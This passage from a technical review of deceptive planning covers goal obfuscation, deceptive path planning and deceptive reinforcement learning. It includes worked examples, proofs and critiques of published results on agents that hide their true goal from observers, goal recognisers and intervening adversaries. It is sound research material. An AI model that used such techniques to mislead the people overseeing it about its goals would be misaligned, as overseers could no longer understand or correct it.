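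The search for ℓ-diverse plans follows the same template as before. Its heuristic first favours a larger minimum distance between the matching plans, then a larger number of them, and then progress towards the goal. The planner also needs a cost limit to make sure it stops. With ℓ at 3 and d at 0.25, average times ranged from 88 to 593 seconds depending on the domain and the distance measure. Two of the ten depot problems were unsolvable with all three measures.

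### An adversary who reruns the planner

If an adversary reruns the planning program with each candidate as the true goal, the results will often differ, because the program requires the true goal to hold in the real state but a decoy to hold only in at least one state in the belief. Suppose the readings from the blocks example fit all three goals, but the program produces them only when its true goal is A on B. The adversary can then identify the goal, even though the plan is 3-ambiguous. Chakraborti and colleagues call such a plan private but not secure.

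In the 2018 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the heuristic. A single rerun would then prove little, but the adversary could still learn about the goal by running the program thousands of times for each goal and comparing how often it produces the readings she saw, since noise alone doesn't make those frequencies equal.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more thorough repair, in which the agent randomises the goal it gives the planner. The agent draws k − 1 decoys at random and adds its true goal to make a set of k. It then picks one member at random and runs the planner as if that were the true goal. The planner has to find readings that fit all k goals and keep a matching plan for each. The agent then carries out the plan that reaches its true goal. In the blocks example, it might give the planner the goal of putting D on C and get back the plan in the third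 column of the table. It would then follow the plan in the second column, which gives the same readings. If the adversary reruns the program, she can discover at most the goal that the agent gave the planner.

### The 1/k bound

Sreedharan and colleagues claim that with this method, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of inferring the true goal. They argue that the planner is given the real goal only one time in k. A fuller proof shows which assumptions the bound depends on.

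Let K be the set of k goals, G the real goal and H the goal given to the planner. The agent picks H from K with equal probability, whatever its real goal is, and the readings o depend only on K and H. Therefore, for every G in K:

P(o | G, K) = (1/k) × the sum of P(o | H, K) over all H in K

The right-hand side doesn't contain G, so the readings are equally likely whichever member of K is the real goal. The choice of K doesn't favour any of its members either, because the agent drew the decoys at random. By Bayes' rule, the adversary's probabilities for the goals in K must then stay in the same proportions as her priors:

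P(G | o, K) = P(G) / (sum of the priors of the goals in K)

If all the priors are equal, this is exactly 1/k. An adversary who doesn't know K has to average over the sets K could be. Each goal has probability 1/k in the sets that contain it and 0 in the others, so the average can't exceed 1/k, which completes the proof.

The bound fails when the priors are unequal. Suppose the thieves from the opening example know from experience that the van goes to one bank 60 per cent of the time and to each of two others 20 per cent of the time. The driver uses secure obfuscation with k = 3. The thieves learn nothing from the readings, so they wait at the first bank and are right 60 per cent of the time, well above the bound of 33 per cent. With k = 2, if the set contains the first bank and one of the others, the first bank's probability rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.

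The proposition in Sreedharan and colleagues' book requires only that the goals be independent. It also needs them to be equally probable, a condition the book adds in a later proposition about mixed observers.

With random decoys, the method therefore guarantees that the adversary learns only which k goals are in the set. Even that can help her, because with five equally likely goals and a k of 3, her chance of guessing right rises from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3.

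The agent can also leak its goal through its choice of decoys. The 2018 paper suggests choosing decoys that maximise the obfuscation, but if the best decoys depend on the true goal, the adversary can use them as a clue to it. Failed searches can also leak the goal. Suppose there are three equally likely banks, North, Central and South, and k is 2. The planner can find ambiguous routes for North with Central and for Central with South, but not for North with South. If the driver keeps drawing decoys until one works, a van bound for North always uses the set of North and Central, while a van bound for Central uses it only half the time. Thieves who recognise that set should therefore wait at North, where they will be right two times in three instead of one in two. The basic planner tries other decoys when a search fails, so a secure version would need to handle failed searches differently.

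### Allies and adversaries watching at once

The delivery truck in the first section had to inform a friendly observer and confuse a hostile one. Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) formalise this task. The agent must know both observers' sensor models. Each observer keeps her own belief and updates it by the rule given earlier.

In the truck example, packages 1 and 2 are at factory A, and packages 3 and 4 are at factory B. The candidate goals are the six possible pairs of packages. Only the ally can tell which factory a package came from.

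Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference. They count the goals still possible for the adversary, subtract the number still possible for the ally, and divide by n − 1, where n is the number of candidate goals:

GD = (goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the ally) / (n − 1)

The best score is 1, when the adversary can't rule out any goal and the ally has only the true one left. A score of 0 means both have the same number of goals left, and a negative score means the ally has more left than the adversary.

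| Truck's load | Pairs possible for the adversary | Pairs possible for the ally | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package from each factory | 6 | 4 | (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 |
| Both packages from factory A | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1)/5 = 1 |

The comparison assumes that the truck can choose its load. If a customer has ordered packages 1 and 3, the truck has to visit both factories, and it can't score more than 0.4. The ally would get the same readings if the truck delivered package 2 instead of 1 or package 4 instead of 3, so she can't rule out any of the four mixed pairs, however the truck drives.

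Plans with the same score can also differ in how much the ally learns. With six candidate goals, a plan that leaves the adversary three possibilities and the ally one also scores 0.4. The ally then knows the goal, whereas the truck that visits both factories leaves her with four possibilities. To avoid this, the agent can require that at least k goals remain possible for the adversary and at most j for the ally. When all the goals are equally probable, the true goal then has a probability of at most 1/k for the adversary and at least 1/j for the ally.

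### Finding plans for two observers

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two ways to compute such plans. The first is an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. The unknowns represent the agent's action and state at each step, along with each observer's readings, the states in her belief and the goals that hold in her final belief. The constraints require the agent to reach its true goal and both beliefs to follow the update rule. A solver then finds the plan of a given length that maximises the number of goals possible in the adversary's final belief minus the number possible in the ally's. A longer plan might score higher.

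The printed constraints appear to be incomplete. They make the solver count a goal when some state in the final belief satisfies it, but they don't prevent it from counting a goal that no state satisfies. Since the solver's objective is to raise the adversary's total, it could count goals that she has already ruled out. Anyone who implements the program would need to add a constraint against this. The reported scores don't depend on the solver's count, because Kulkarni and colleagues counted the goals in the beliefs directly.

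The alternative is to extend the search described above to both the adversary's belief and the ally's. The user sets k and j in advance, and the search stops at the first plan that satisfies both. Its heuristic favours states that are close to the true goal, where the adversary's belief is close to the decoys and the ally's belief is far from the goals that the agent wants her to rule out.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary planner that ignored the observers, using three small domains with 30 problems in each and three candidate goals per problem. In one domain, an 8-by-8 grid, the adversary could tell vertical moves from horizontal ones, while the ally could tell moves north or east from moves south or west. Each observer's sensor had two possible readings, so the ally's was no finer than the adversary's.

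The integer program achieved the highest goal difference in all three domains. The search was faster and found shorter plans. The ordinary planner was the fastest but had the lowest goal difference.

The integer program needs a separate unknown for every state at every step, and it didn't run on three larger domains, which had five candidate goals per problem. The search solved 83 of the 90 problems in these domains within its 20-minute limit. It also achieved higher goal differences than planners designed only to confuse the adversary or only to inform the ally. Some of those planners' plans scored below zero.

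Its average scores in the larger domains were 0.26 for blocks, 0.24 for logistics and 0.36 for a domain with drivers and trucks. With five candidate goals, these scores mean the adversary typically had only one to one and a half more goals left to consider than the ally.

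## Making a false goal look likely

The agents in the previous section relied on coarse sensors. An agent can also mislead an observer who sees every step, if she ranks goals by probability. It does this by choosing positions from which a decoy looks at least as likely as the true goal. Masters and Sardina calculated how close an agent can get to its true goal this way. Their observer uses the shorter cost formula, starts with equal priors and doesn't expect a trick.

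### Truthful and deceptive steps

A step is truthful if the observer gives the true goal a higher probability than every decoy. All other steps are deceptive, including those where the true goal and a decoy are tied as most likely. The last deceptive step on a path is called the last deceptive point. After it, the true goal remains the most likely until the agent arrives.

A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive. If some of those steps are truthful, the path is only weakly deceptive, and an observer who acts at a truthful step will pick the right goal.

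Masters and Sardina propose three measures of how deceptive a path is. One of them, magnitude, applies to a single step. When a decoy looks more likely than the true goal, magnitude is the decoy's probability minus the true goal's. When the aim is ambiguity, they use Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally probable (their printed formula omits the minus sign). They left magnitude for later work, and *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* is based on it.

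Density depends on how many chances the observer has to be right:

density = 1 / (number of truthful steps on the path)

Extent is how near the agent gets to its goal before the deception ends. Counting steps would be a poor way to measure this. In the paper's example, one path has its last deceptive point at step 312 and still has 200 steps to go, while another has it at step 203 with only 10 to go. The first path deceives for longer, but the second gets closer to its goal unrecognised. An agent could also delay the last deceptive point indefinitely by walking in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore ignore the distance walked and measure path completion, where s is the start, g the true goal and n the agent's position:

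completion(n) = optc(s, g) − optc(n, g)

The extent of a path is its completion at the last deceptive point.

### The radius around the true goal

Extent has an upper limit, which follows from the cost formula. Let a be the cost from the start to the true goal, b the cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cost between the two goals. At the agent's current position, let x be the remaining cost to the true goal and y the remaining cost to the decoy. The observer ranks the true goal above the decoy when:

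x − a < y − b

By the triangle inequality, travelling between the goals through the agent's position can't be cheaper than travelling directly, so x + y ≥ c. This means that y is at least c − x. The true goal must therefore rank higher whenever x − a < (c − x) − b, which rearranges to:

x < (c + a − b) / 2

Within this distance of the true goal, the decoy always looks less likely than the true goal, whatever route the agent took. If there are several decoys, the true goal has to look more likely than all of them, so the radius is the smallest of the decoys' individual values.

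The result matches Masters and Sardina's formula. They derive it by finding the tipping point on the optimal route between the goals, where both are equally likely, and solving for its distance from the true goal. They call the distance from the true goal to the nearest deceptive location the radius of maximum probability. On a road map, the tipping point may fall between two junctions, and the formula then gives only a lower bound on that radius.

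The proof also works only if travel takes the same time in both directions, although the paper's definition of a map allows one-way roads. Suppose a depot is five minutes from a junction and each of two banks is one minute beyond it, but one-way roads mean that driving from the true bank to the other takes 11 minutes. The formula gives a radius of 5.5 minutes. A van at the junction is inside that radius, only one minute from the true bank, yet both banks are still equally likely destinations.

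The best decoys lie beyond the true goal. If the shortest route to the decoy passes through the true goal, then b = a + c and the radius is 0. A decoy on the way to the true goal is much less useful, because the radius is the whole distance between them.

### Misleading routes on the grid

On the grid from earlier, the agent starts at (0,0), its true goal is at (4,6) and the decoy is at (−4,6). Each goal is 10 steps from the start, and the goals are 8 steps apart, so the radius is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. The cell (0,6), halfway along the top row, is 4 steps from the true goal, and the two goals look equally likely there. No route's last deceptive point can be closer to the true goal than this.

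The table compares five routes, with β at 1.

| Route | Cost | Steps with decoy ahead | Highest P(decoy) | Truthful steps | Last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to (4,0), then up | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | (0,0) |
| Up to (0,6), then right | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | (0,6) |
| Up to (0,6), left to (−2,6), then back | 14 | 3 | 0.982 | 4 | (0,6) |
| Left to (−2,0), up to (−2,6), then right | 14 | 9 | 0.982 | 4 | (0,6) |
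| Left to (−4,0), up to the decoy, then right | 18 | 13 | 0.9997 | 4 | (0,6) |

Going up first costs nothing extra, but it raises the density from 1/10 to 1/4 and the extent from 0 to 6.

The 14-step routes turn at (−2,6), where the true goal is 6 steps away and the decoy is 2. The cost differences are −4 for the true goal and −8 for the decoy, which gives the decoy a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or 0.982. When the agent returns to (0,6), the goals are tied again. The detour therefore leaves both density and extent unchanged.

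The 4 extra steps lead the observer to a wrong belief instead of leaving her undecided. Suppose a guard has to choose which goal to defend by the agent's fifth step. On the 10-step route she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. If the agent moves left at the start, she will defend the decoy. If it goes up first and detours along the top row, the goals are still tied at the fifth step, so the detour comes too late to affect her choice. Both detours also delay the step at which the true goal becomes the more likely one, from step 7 to step 11, but the guard still gets the same 3 steps' notice before the agent arrives.

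A person might not wait that long. The formula gives the same probabilities at (−1,6) whether the agent is walking towards the decoy or away from it. Someone who sees the agent turn round at (−2,6) may immediately stop believing that the decoy is its goal, while the agent still has 6 steps to go. Against such an observer, the longer route is worse than the shorter one.

With equal priors, β affects how confident the observer is but not which goal she ranks first, so it doesn't move the last deceptive point. Unequal priors move that point by an amount that depends on β. If the observer starts out 90 per cent sure of the decoy and β is 1, the agent can walk one step past the midpoint, to (1,6), before she ranks the true goal first. If β is 0.1, she still favours the decoy when the agent is standing on its true goal.

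### Computing a misleading path

Masters and Sardina begin by finding the decoy that gives the smallest radius. From the true goal, they follow the cheapest route towards that decoy and take the first location at or beyond the radius as a target. On the grid, the target is (0,6). They then offer four ways to plan a path:

1. The decoy-first path takes the cheapest route to the decoy and then the cheapest route to the true goal.
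2. The target-first path takes the cheapest route to the target and then continues to the true goal.
3. The biased path also goes through the target. At locations that seem closer to the true goal than to the decoy, the planner multiplies its estimate of the cost to the target by a constant greater than 1, so the search favours the decoy's side.
4. The pruned path comes from a search that discards every truthful location on the way to the target.

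On the open grid, the last three methods all produce the 10-step route. They can differ if the cell at (0,3) is blocked, because the agent must then go round it, and the total cost is 12 on either side. Passing on the right adds at least three truthful steps, each giving the true goal a probability of 0.88. The target-first planner might choose either side because it compares only costs. The biased planner prefers the left, and the pruned planner can't go right.

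If travel costs the same in both directions, the decoy-first path is never truthful before the target. Each step on the lowest-cost route to the decoy reduces the remaining cost to the decoy by the step's full cost, and it can't reduce the remaining cost to the true goal by more. The decoy therefore looks at least as likely as the true goal all the way there and, on the way back, until the agent passes the tipping point. So at least one fully deceptive path always exists, and the pruned search can find one that costs no more than the decoy-first path.

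Masters and Sardina tested the methods on 50 problems from two video-game maps. Each problem had three extra candidate goals in random places. They cut each path off at the radius and checked whether the true goal looked the most likely at various points along the remaining path. The table gives the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each point.

| Path | Average total cost | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
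|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy-first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target-first | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| Biased | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pruned paths were 15 per cent longer than the shortest ones, while the decoy-first paths were 74 per cent longer. The target-first paths were slightly shorter than the pruned ones but often only weakly deceptive. More of them were deceptive at the 99 per cent mark than at the 90 per cent mark, so some must have become truthful and then deceptive again. The bias was meant to prevent this, but the biased paths did no better overall.

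The perfect scores are weak evidence that the paths would deceive other observers, because the recogniser that judged the paths ranked goals the same way as the model used to design them. A more informative result is that staying deceptive throughout made the paths only modestly longer on these maps. The pruned search was about 700 times slower than the target-first method because it calculated probabilities as it went. A heat map calculated in advance would remove most of that delay.

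Masters and Sardina expect people to see through the decoy-first path sooner than their program does, since an agent that reaches the decoy and keeps walking must have wanted something else. Still, people choose such paths themselves. In a 2006 pencil-and-paper study by Jian and colleagues, participants imagined they were under surveillance and drew paths to hide their destination, and heading straight for a decoy was one of the 38 strategies the researchers identified. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method for robots, which head for a decoy until a "Last Obfuscated Turning point" and then plan a path to the real goal.

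An observer who sees the same agent repeatedly could also learn its habits. Masters and Sardina limit their claims to first or one-off encounters. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses repeated encounters.

In goal recognition design, someone changes the layout of a map so that routes to different goals separate sooner, which exposes an agent's goal earlier. Masters and Sardina point out that this also lets a deceptive agent start to imply a false goal sooner.

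### Deception in tasks other than navigation

On a map, the planner can aim for an obvious place between the true goal and the decoy. In a task such as delivering packages, it has to find an equivalent among the possible states of the world. Price and colleagues tried three kinds of intermediate state: landmarks, centroids and minimum covering states.

A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If a locked door blocks the only way to a room, having the key is a landmark for reaching the room. In one of their examples, a robot needs four coloured keys to reach its true goal, and three of them are also needed for a decoy. The shortest plan takes 24 actions. They compare four strategies:

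- Achieve the decoy goal that shares the most landmarks with the true goal, and then go to the true goal. This takes 48 actions.
- Collect only the shared keys, nearest first, before the remaining one. This takes 30 actions.
- Collect the shared keys, then the key needed only for the decoy, then the key needed only for the true goal. This takes 36 actions.
- Collect the true goal's keys in order of how many candidate goals need them. This takes 34 actions.

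*Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other two kinds of state. A centroid has the lowest average cost to the candidate goals, while a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum cost. For example, a cell that is 1, 3 and 5 steps from three goals and a cell that is 3 steps from each both have an average of 3, but the first has a maximum of 5 and the second a maximum of 3. On the two-goal grid, every cell on the top row between the goals is a centroid, and (0,6) is the minimum covering state.

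That cell is also the best last deceptive point, but only because the start is equally far from both goals. The radius formula depends on the starting position, unlike the definition of a minimum covering state. Chakraborti and colleagues note a similar parallel between the last deceptive point and "equidistant states" in task planning.

An agent that goes through one of these states leaves the observer unsure. Price and colleagues also calculate the states without the true goal, which draws the agent towards the decoys. Other versions use only the true goal and the candidate nearest the start, or look for the state farthest from the goals instead of the closest. Together with the landmark strategies, this makes twelve methods. For comparison, Price and colleagues include a plain simulation strategy, which heads for the decoy closest to the true goal.

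### Scoring deceptive plans

Price and colleagues regard ambiguity as truthful, so they use a different test from the step-by-step one above, and it needs no recogniser. They count an action as truthful if it begins some optimal plan from the current state to the true goal, and as deceptive otherwise. On the grid, all ten steps of the up-then-right route are truthful, and each 14-step route has only two deceptive steps, the ones to the left.

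They combine two ratios into a deception score:

quantity = deceptive actions / all actions

deception cost = (plan's cost − optimal cost) / plan's cost

score = quantity / deception cost

An optimal plan scores 0. The 14-step routes have a quantity of 2/14 and a deception cost of 4/14, so they score 0.5. The 18-step route through the decoy also scores 0.5, as does every misleading route on a plain grid, because each step away from the goal needs another step to undo it. A route with d deceptive steps is 2d steps longer than an optimal one, so its score is d/2d, or 0.5.

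The published averages for navigation fit this pattern. None is above 0.50, and all are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each of the ten test problems scored either 0.5 or 0. One worked example lists a score of 0.8 for a grid plan with one deceptive action and a deception cost of 0.25, which seems to be an error. The optimal plan has 6 actions, so this one must have 8, and its score should be (1/8)/(2/8), or 0.5.

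In a delivery task, the agent may not have to undo its deceptive actions. It can load an irrelevant package and leave it in the truck, so it gets a higher score for the same number of deceptive actions. Scores from different domains therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Results against goal recognisers

Price and colleagues also tested their plans against two goal recognisers in navigation, word-building with lettered blocks, and logistics. Each domain had ten problems with three candidate goals each. One recogniser, called mirroring, compares costs by their ratio, and the other adds information about landmarks. The table shows the share of each plan during which the recogniser failed to rank the true goal first. Figures before the slash are for plain mirroring, and those after it are for the landmark version.

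| Strategy | Navigation: cost | Score | Not ranked first | Logistics: cost | Score | Not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 0 | 72% / 31% | 13.7 | 0 | 44% / 40% |
| Simulation | 14.0 | 0.50 | 92% / 83% | 21.3 | 0.72 | 90% / 91% |
| Decoy with most similar landmarks | 15.6 | 0.50 | 88% / 85% | 22.3 | 0.72 | 90% / 91% |
| Centroid of all goals | 10.8 | 0.30 | 79% / 69% | 16.7 | 0.81 | 48% / 41% |
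| Minimum covering state, true goal and nearest candidate | 8.2 | 0.10 | 85% / 75% | 16.0 | 0.85 | 69% / 54% |

In navigation, plain mirroring failed to rank the true goal first for 72 per cent of the optimal plans, which were not designed to deceive. It failed for 92 per cent of the simulation plans, an increase of only 20 percentage points. The landmark version failed less often on the optimal plans, and deceptive plans raised its failure rate by more.

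Price and colleagues conclude that centroids and minimum covering states worked best in logistics, which is true of their deception scores but not of how often they fooled the recognisers. The centroid plans scored 0.81 but fooled the recognisers barely more often than optimal plans did, while the two strategies that went all the way to a decoy fooled both recognisers about 90 per cent of the time. In navigation, the minimum covering state in the last row had one of the lowest scores, yet it fooled the recognisers nearly as often as simulation did, at a much lower cost. Its plans were mostly ambiguous, and ambiguity does not raise the score.

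An agent facing this kind of recogniser has good reason to use ambiguous actions, whether or not they count as deception. The score is more useful to a designer who doesn't know which recogniser the observer will use, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent will mislead any particular observer.

The methods also differ in computing time. In logistics, the landmark strategies took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds on average, while the centroid and covering-state strategies took between 14 and 151 seconds. Searching through all reachable states, with a call to a planner for each goal, took up much of that time. *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Karpas, 2022) rewrites the problem in a form that makes the search orders of magnitude faster. Price and colleagues plan to adopt one of Karpas's methods in future work.

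### Why the deception ends before arrival

Under full observation, the radius usually makes the true goal look most likely before the agent arrives. How much this matters depends on what the observer can do in the time left. If the convoy's last deceptive point is four minutes from its destination and the assassin needs ten minutes to get there, the deception has lasted long enough.

Even where the radius is 0 or the roads run one way, a decoy can't look more likely than the true goal when the agent arrives, provided that the priors are equal and each goal is a single place. At the true goal, the remaining cost is 0, so the true goal's cost difference is −a and the decoy's is c − b. Since the agent could reach the decoy by way of the true goal, b is at most a + c, so the decoy's difference can't be lower than −a. At best the decoy ties with the true goal until the agent stops. Masters and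 Sardina assume that the observer sees the agent stop, as one further observation after the last step.

In Sreedharan and colleagues' account, a plan that deceives an observer who sees everything would have to end at a decoy goal, but the agent needs to reach its true one. In some tasks it can reach both. Suppose the agent wants only package 1 at the depot, and the decoy goal is to have packages 1 and 2 there. If it delivers both, an observer who has seen every action will still rank the decoy first at the end. The agent's true goal stays hidden, but only because the agent has carried out the whole decoy plan.

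## Planning against observers that learn or intervene

The planners in the last two sections need a complete model of the agent's world, and they assume an observer who only watches and never gets better at it. Researchers first removed the need for a complete model by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Later work added observers who block the agent's path or learn from earlier journeys.

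### Learning to act ambiguously

In reinforcement learning, a reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a reward or penalty to each step. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the candidate goals with candidate reward functions. The observer knows all the candidates but not which one the agent is pursuing. In their path-planning tests, each destination gave a reward of 10,000, and every straight step carried a penalty of 1.

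For each candidate r, the agent has a Q-function. Q_r(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for r. The agent uses these values to measure how poorly its behaviour so far would serve each candidate:

Δ_r = the sum, over all steps taken, of Q_r(s, a) − (the highest Q_r available in s)

Δ_r is 0 if every step was the best one for r, and negative otherwise. The agent assumes the observer gives each candidate r a probability proportional to e^(Δ_r) times its prior.

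On the open grid from earlier, this matches the cost-difference formula with β = 1, as long as the agent doesn't discount later rewards. A first step to the right is optimal for the true goal, so that goal's Δ is 0. For the decoy, the same step wastes two moves, one out and one back, so the decoy's Δ is −2. The true goal's probability is again 0.88.

In Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model, the agent predicts these probabilities for each possible action and takes the action that leaves the highest entropy. A step to the right would leave 0.53 bits and a step up 1 bit, the maximum for two goals, so the agent goes up. It considers only actions that make progress towards its real reward, so at the top of the grid it turns right and arrives in 10 steps. It also ignores any decoy that an action would move it away from. Without this rule, the agent zigzags, trying to keep every goal equally likely.

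Their irrationality model instead makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain by any goal. It scores each action by a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × (Q-value for the real reward, scaled from 0 to 1) + α × (1 − the highest Δ of any candidate)

The agent's history matters here. If it steps up and then back down on the grid, the observer's probabilities return to 0.50 each, but the second bracket rises from 1 to 3 because the agent has wasted two steps whatever its goal is.

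Liu and colleagues tested both models on 40 path-planning layouts and on maps from the game Pacman. A goal-recognition program calculated the probability of the most likely decoy minus that of the true goal, averaged over each path. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrationality model −0.13 with α at 0.3 and −0.009 at the higher setting. (The paper gives that setting as 0.5 in the design and 0.6 in the results.) All the scores are negative, so on average even the most deceptive agent only made the best decoy seem about as likely as the true goal. Some of that agent's paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model's paths were shorter than those of either irrationality agent.

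The 69 human participants knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of a path they did little better than chance, even with the honest agent, and early on they tended to think it was heading for a false destination, presumably because they expected a trick. At the three-quarter mark, participants still favoured decoys when watching the deceptive agents, while the program had, on average, identified the true goal. On maps with three goals, however, participants who had seen three quarters of the path were more accurate with the ambiguity model than with the honest agent, but by less than 3 percentage points. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since everyone who finished earned the same four dollars.

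### Learning without a map

For path planning, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-functions by value iteration, which requires knowing in advance what every action does. An agent without that knowledge has to learn Q-values from experience. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) found that the ambiguity model works badly in this case. The model trains a separate honest learner for each candidate goal, and each learner mostly explores the direct routes to its own goal. An ambiguous route runs between those routes, through places that none of the learners has explored much. The Q-values there are poor, so the agent makes moves that neither mislead anyone nor bring it closer to its goal, and sometimes it never arrives.

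Their alternative, DEAM, trains the learners together while the agent is already behaving deceptively, so they gain experience in the places it will later pass through. Each learner proposes an action, the agent usually takes the one that leaves the observer most uncertain, and all the learners learn from the result. The choice is more random early in training, because otherwise a learner whose Q-values happened to be large would have its proposals chosen too often, collect more reward and become even more dominant. The agent compares only the proposed actions, so it can also choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions.

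On the 40 grid layouts, DEAM's path cost was 1.1 times the optimum, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map. DEAM also hid the goal about as well as the version that knew the map. In the continuous environment, the older ambiguity model often failed to reach its goal, which is the main reason it seemed to hide that goal best towards the end of the path.

A DEAM agent still needs retraining for every new map. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained agents that can work on new maps without retraining. A graph neural network treats a map as linked points and calculates a value for each point from its neighbours, so the same network works on maps of any size. They trained one agent to be ambiguous and another to exaggerate, which means making a decoy look like the likely goal. Training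 used six small grids, with a new start, goal, decoy and time limit for each episode.

The time limit controls how deceptive the agent is. With no spare steps, it takes the shortest path, and with 30, 60 or 90 spare steps, it takes progressively larger detours. The user can change the limit during a journey. The agents also worked in a simulated forest with continuous positions, but extra time there made the ambiguous agent's path more crooked rather than more ambiguous.

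Fatemi and colleagues say their agents rely on local perception, since each sees only the part of the map within a few steps. But in the grid tests, the network also received the length of the shortest path from every visible point to the goal and to the decoy, which an agent could not work out from a local view of a map with walls. The forest was a fairer test of local perception because the network received straight-line distances instead. The evidence that the agents generalise consists mostly of example paths, and on the new grids the researchers picked starts and goals that they thought would best show the deception.

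### When the observer can act

When an observer can chase the agent or block its way, rather than only watch, a false belief matters only if it changes what she does. Lewis and Miller tested this with a pirate who tries to reach the agent's goal first. He runs the same kind of goal recogniser as before and heads for whichever goal it ranks highest. On the grids, he captured DEAM in 54.0 per cent of runs, the ambiguity model with a known map in 57.1 per cent, and the honest agent in 64.5 per cent. The ambiguity model trained without a map was captured most often, in 79.5 per cent of runs, because its wandering let the pirate overtake it even after he had been fooled.

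DEAM's advantage over honesty was smaller than Lewis and Miller expected, and they identify two ways in which its deception backfired. In some runs the agent made a detour that lowered the pirate's confidence in the true goal without changing which goal he ranked first, so the detour only lost time. In others the pirate believed the agent was heading for the decoy, but the decoy lay on his way to the true goal. On the example grid, a pirate who started at (−10,6) and headed for the decoy at (−4,6) would move closer to the true goal at (4,6). DEAM can't avoid this mistake because it doesn't consider the pirate's position.

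Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, build the observer's decision into the agent's objective. Their observer can place one obstacle at any of several known points. For each obstacle i and candidate goal G, J(i, G) is the agent's cost of reaching G once the obstacle is in place. If her belief in each goal is b(G), she chooses the obstacle that maximises the cost she expects to cause:

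i* = the obstacle i with the highest sum, over all goals, of b(G) × J(i, G)

Suppose there are two goals and two possible obstacles, with these costs for the agent:

| Obstacle | Cost of reaching the true goal | Cost of reaching the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 14 |
| Right | 16 | 10 |

If the observer gives the true goal a probability of p, she expects the agent's route to have a length of 10 + 6p with the right-hand obstacle and 14 − 4p with the left-hand one. She therefore chooses the right-hand obstacle, which makes the expected route longer, whenever p is above 0.4. An agent that keeps both goals equally likely (p = 0.5), which is ideal against a passive observer, will have its road blocked. An agent that lowers p to 0.39 avoids that obstacle, and a longer detour that lowered p to 0.02 would gain it nothing more.

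Suttle and colleagues propose two objectives. The first, which they compare to exaggeration, minimises J(i*, G*), where G* is the true goal, so it steers the observer towards the obstacle that hurts the agent least. The second, which they compare to ambiguity, minimises the cost that the observer expects to cause. In the example, an agent using the second objective would aim for a p of exactly 0.4, where both obstacles look equally good to the observer. That seems risky, because she could choose either.

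The tests of these objectives used two small grid worlds. Each has a period, called the critical deception window, when a small change in the agent's position can change the observer's belief and her choice of obstacle can greatly change the agent's cost. The window runs from step 1 to step 5 in one grid and from step 19 to step 30 in the other. When the observer intervened within the window, the new methods generally gave the agent a lower cost than methods designed for passive observers. They also matched or beat a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle. But in the second grid an older ambiguity method did better than them after step 26, and in the first grid the older methods did better outside the window. The advantage of the new methods therefore depends on when the observer intervenes, which the agent may not control.

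The older methods also wasted steps on detours towards decoys that no obstacle could make harder to reach. The cautious planner ignores the observer's beliefs, and its computation can double with each possible obstacle, whereas Suttle and colleagues' methods need only one more set of calculations. However, their formulas measure J from the agent's starting point, so the observer ranks the obstacles without considering how far the agent has already travelled. She also doesn't suspect that its movements may be meant to mislead her.

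### A hidden defender

In Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023), *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, the observer is also the deceiver. In one example, a thief enters a showroom to steal a diamond. He has a map and believes that when he enters a room, one of its doors opens at random. In fact, a hidden defender chooses the door and tries to lead him into a room he can't escape from. The defender of a computer network could similarly choose which password an intruder obtains from a break-in. The defender knows about the attacker, who doesn't know that the defender exists. The paper assumes this and doesn't cover how the defender detected the attacker.

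The defender knows what the attacker wants and how he believes the environment works, but not exactly what he will do. It assumes that he usually picks actions with high Q-values and sometimes picks worse ones. At each step, it either leaves the result of his action to chance or chooses a result that he thinks is possible. Cates and colleagues show that the defender's task is an ordinary single-agent planning problem, because an attacker who suspects nothing won't respond to the defender's strategy. In this model, an ideal defender never leaves the attacker better off than he would be without a defender.

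The attacker might become suspicious if the results looked too strange, so the defender may act for only K steps. To calculate K, Cates and colleagues assume the attacker initially considers two hypotheses equally likely: his model is right, or every action can lead to any state with equal probability. K is the length of the shortest possible sequence of events that the second hypothesis would explain better.

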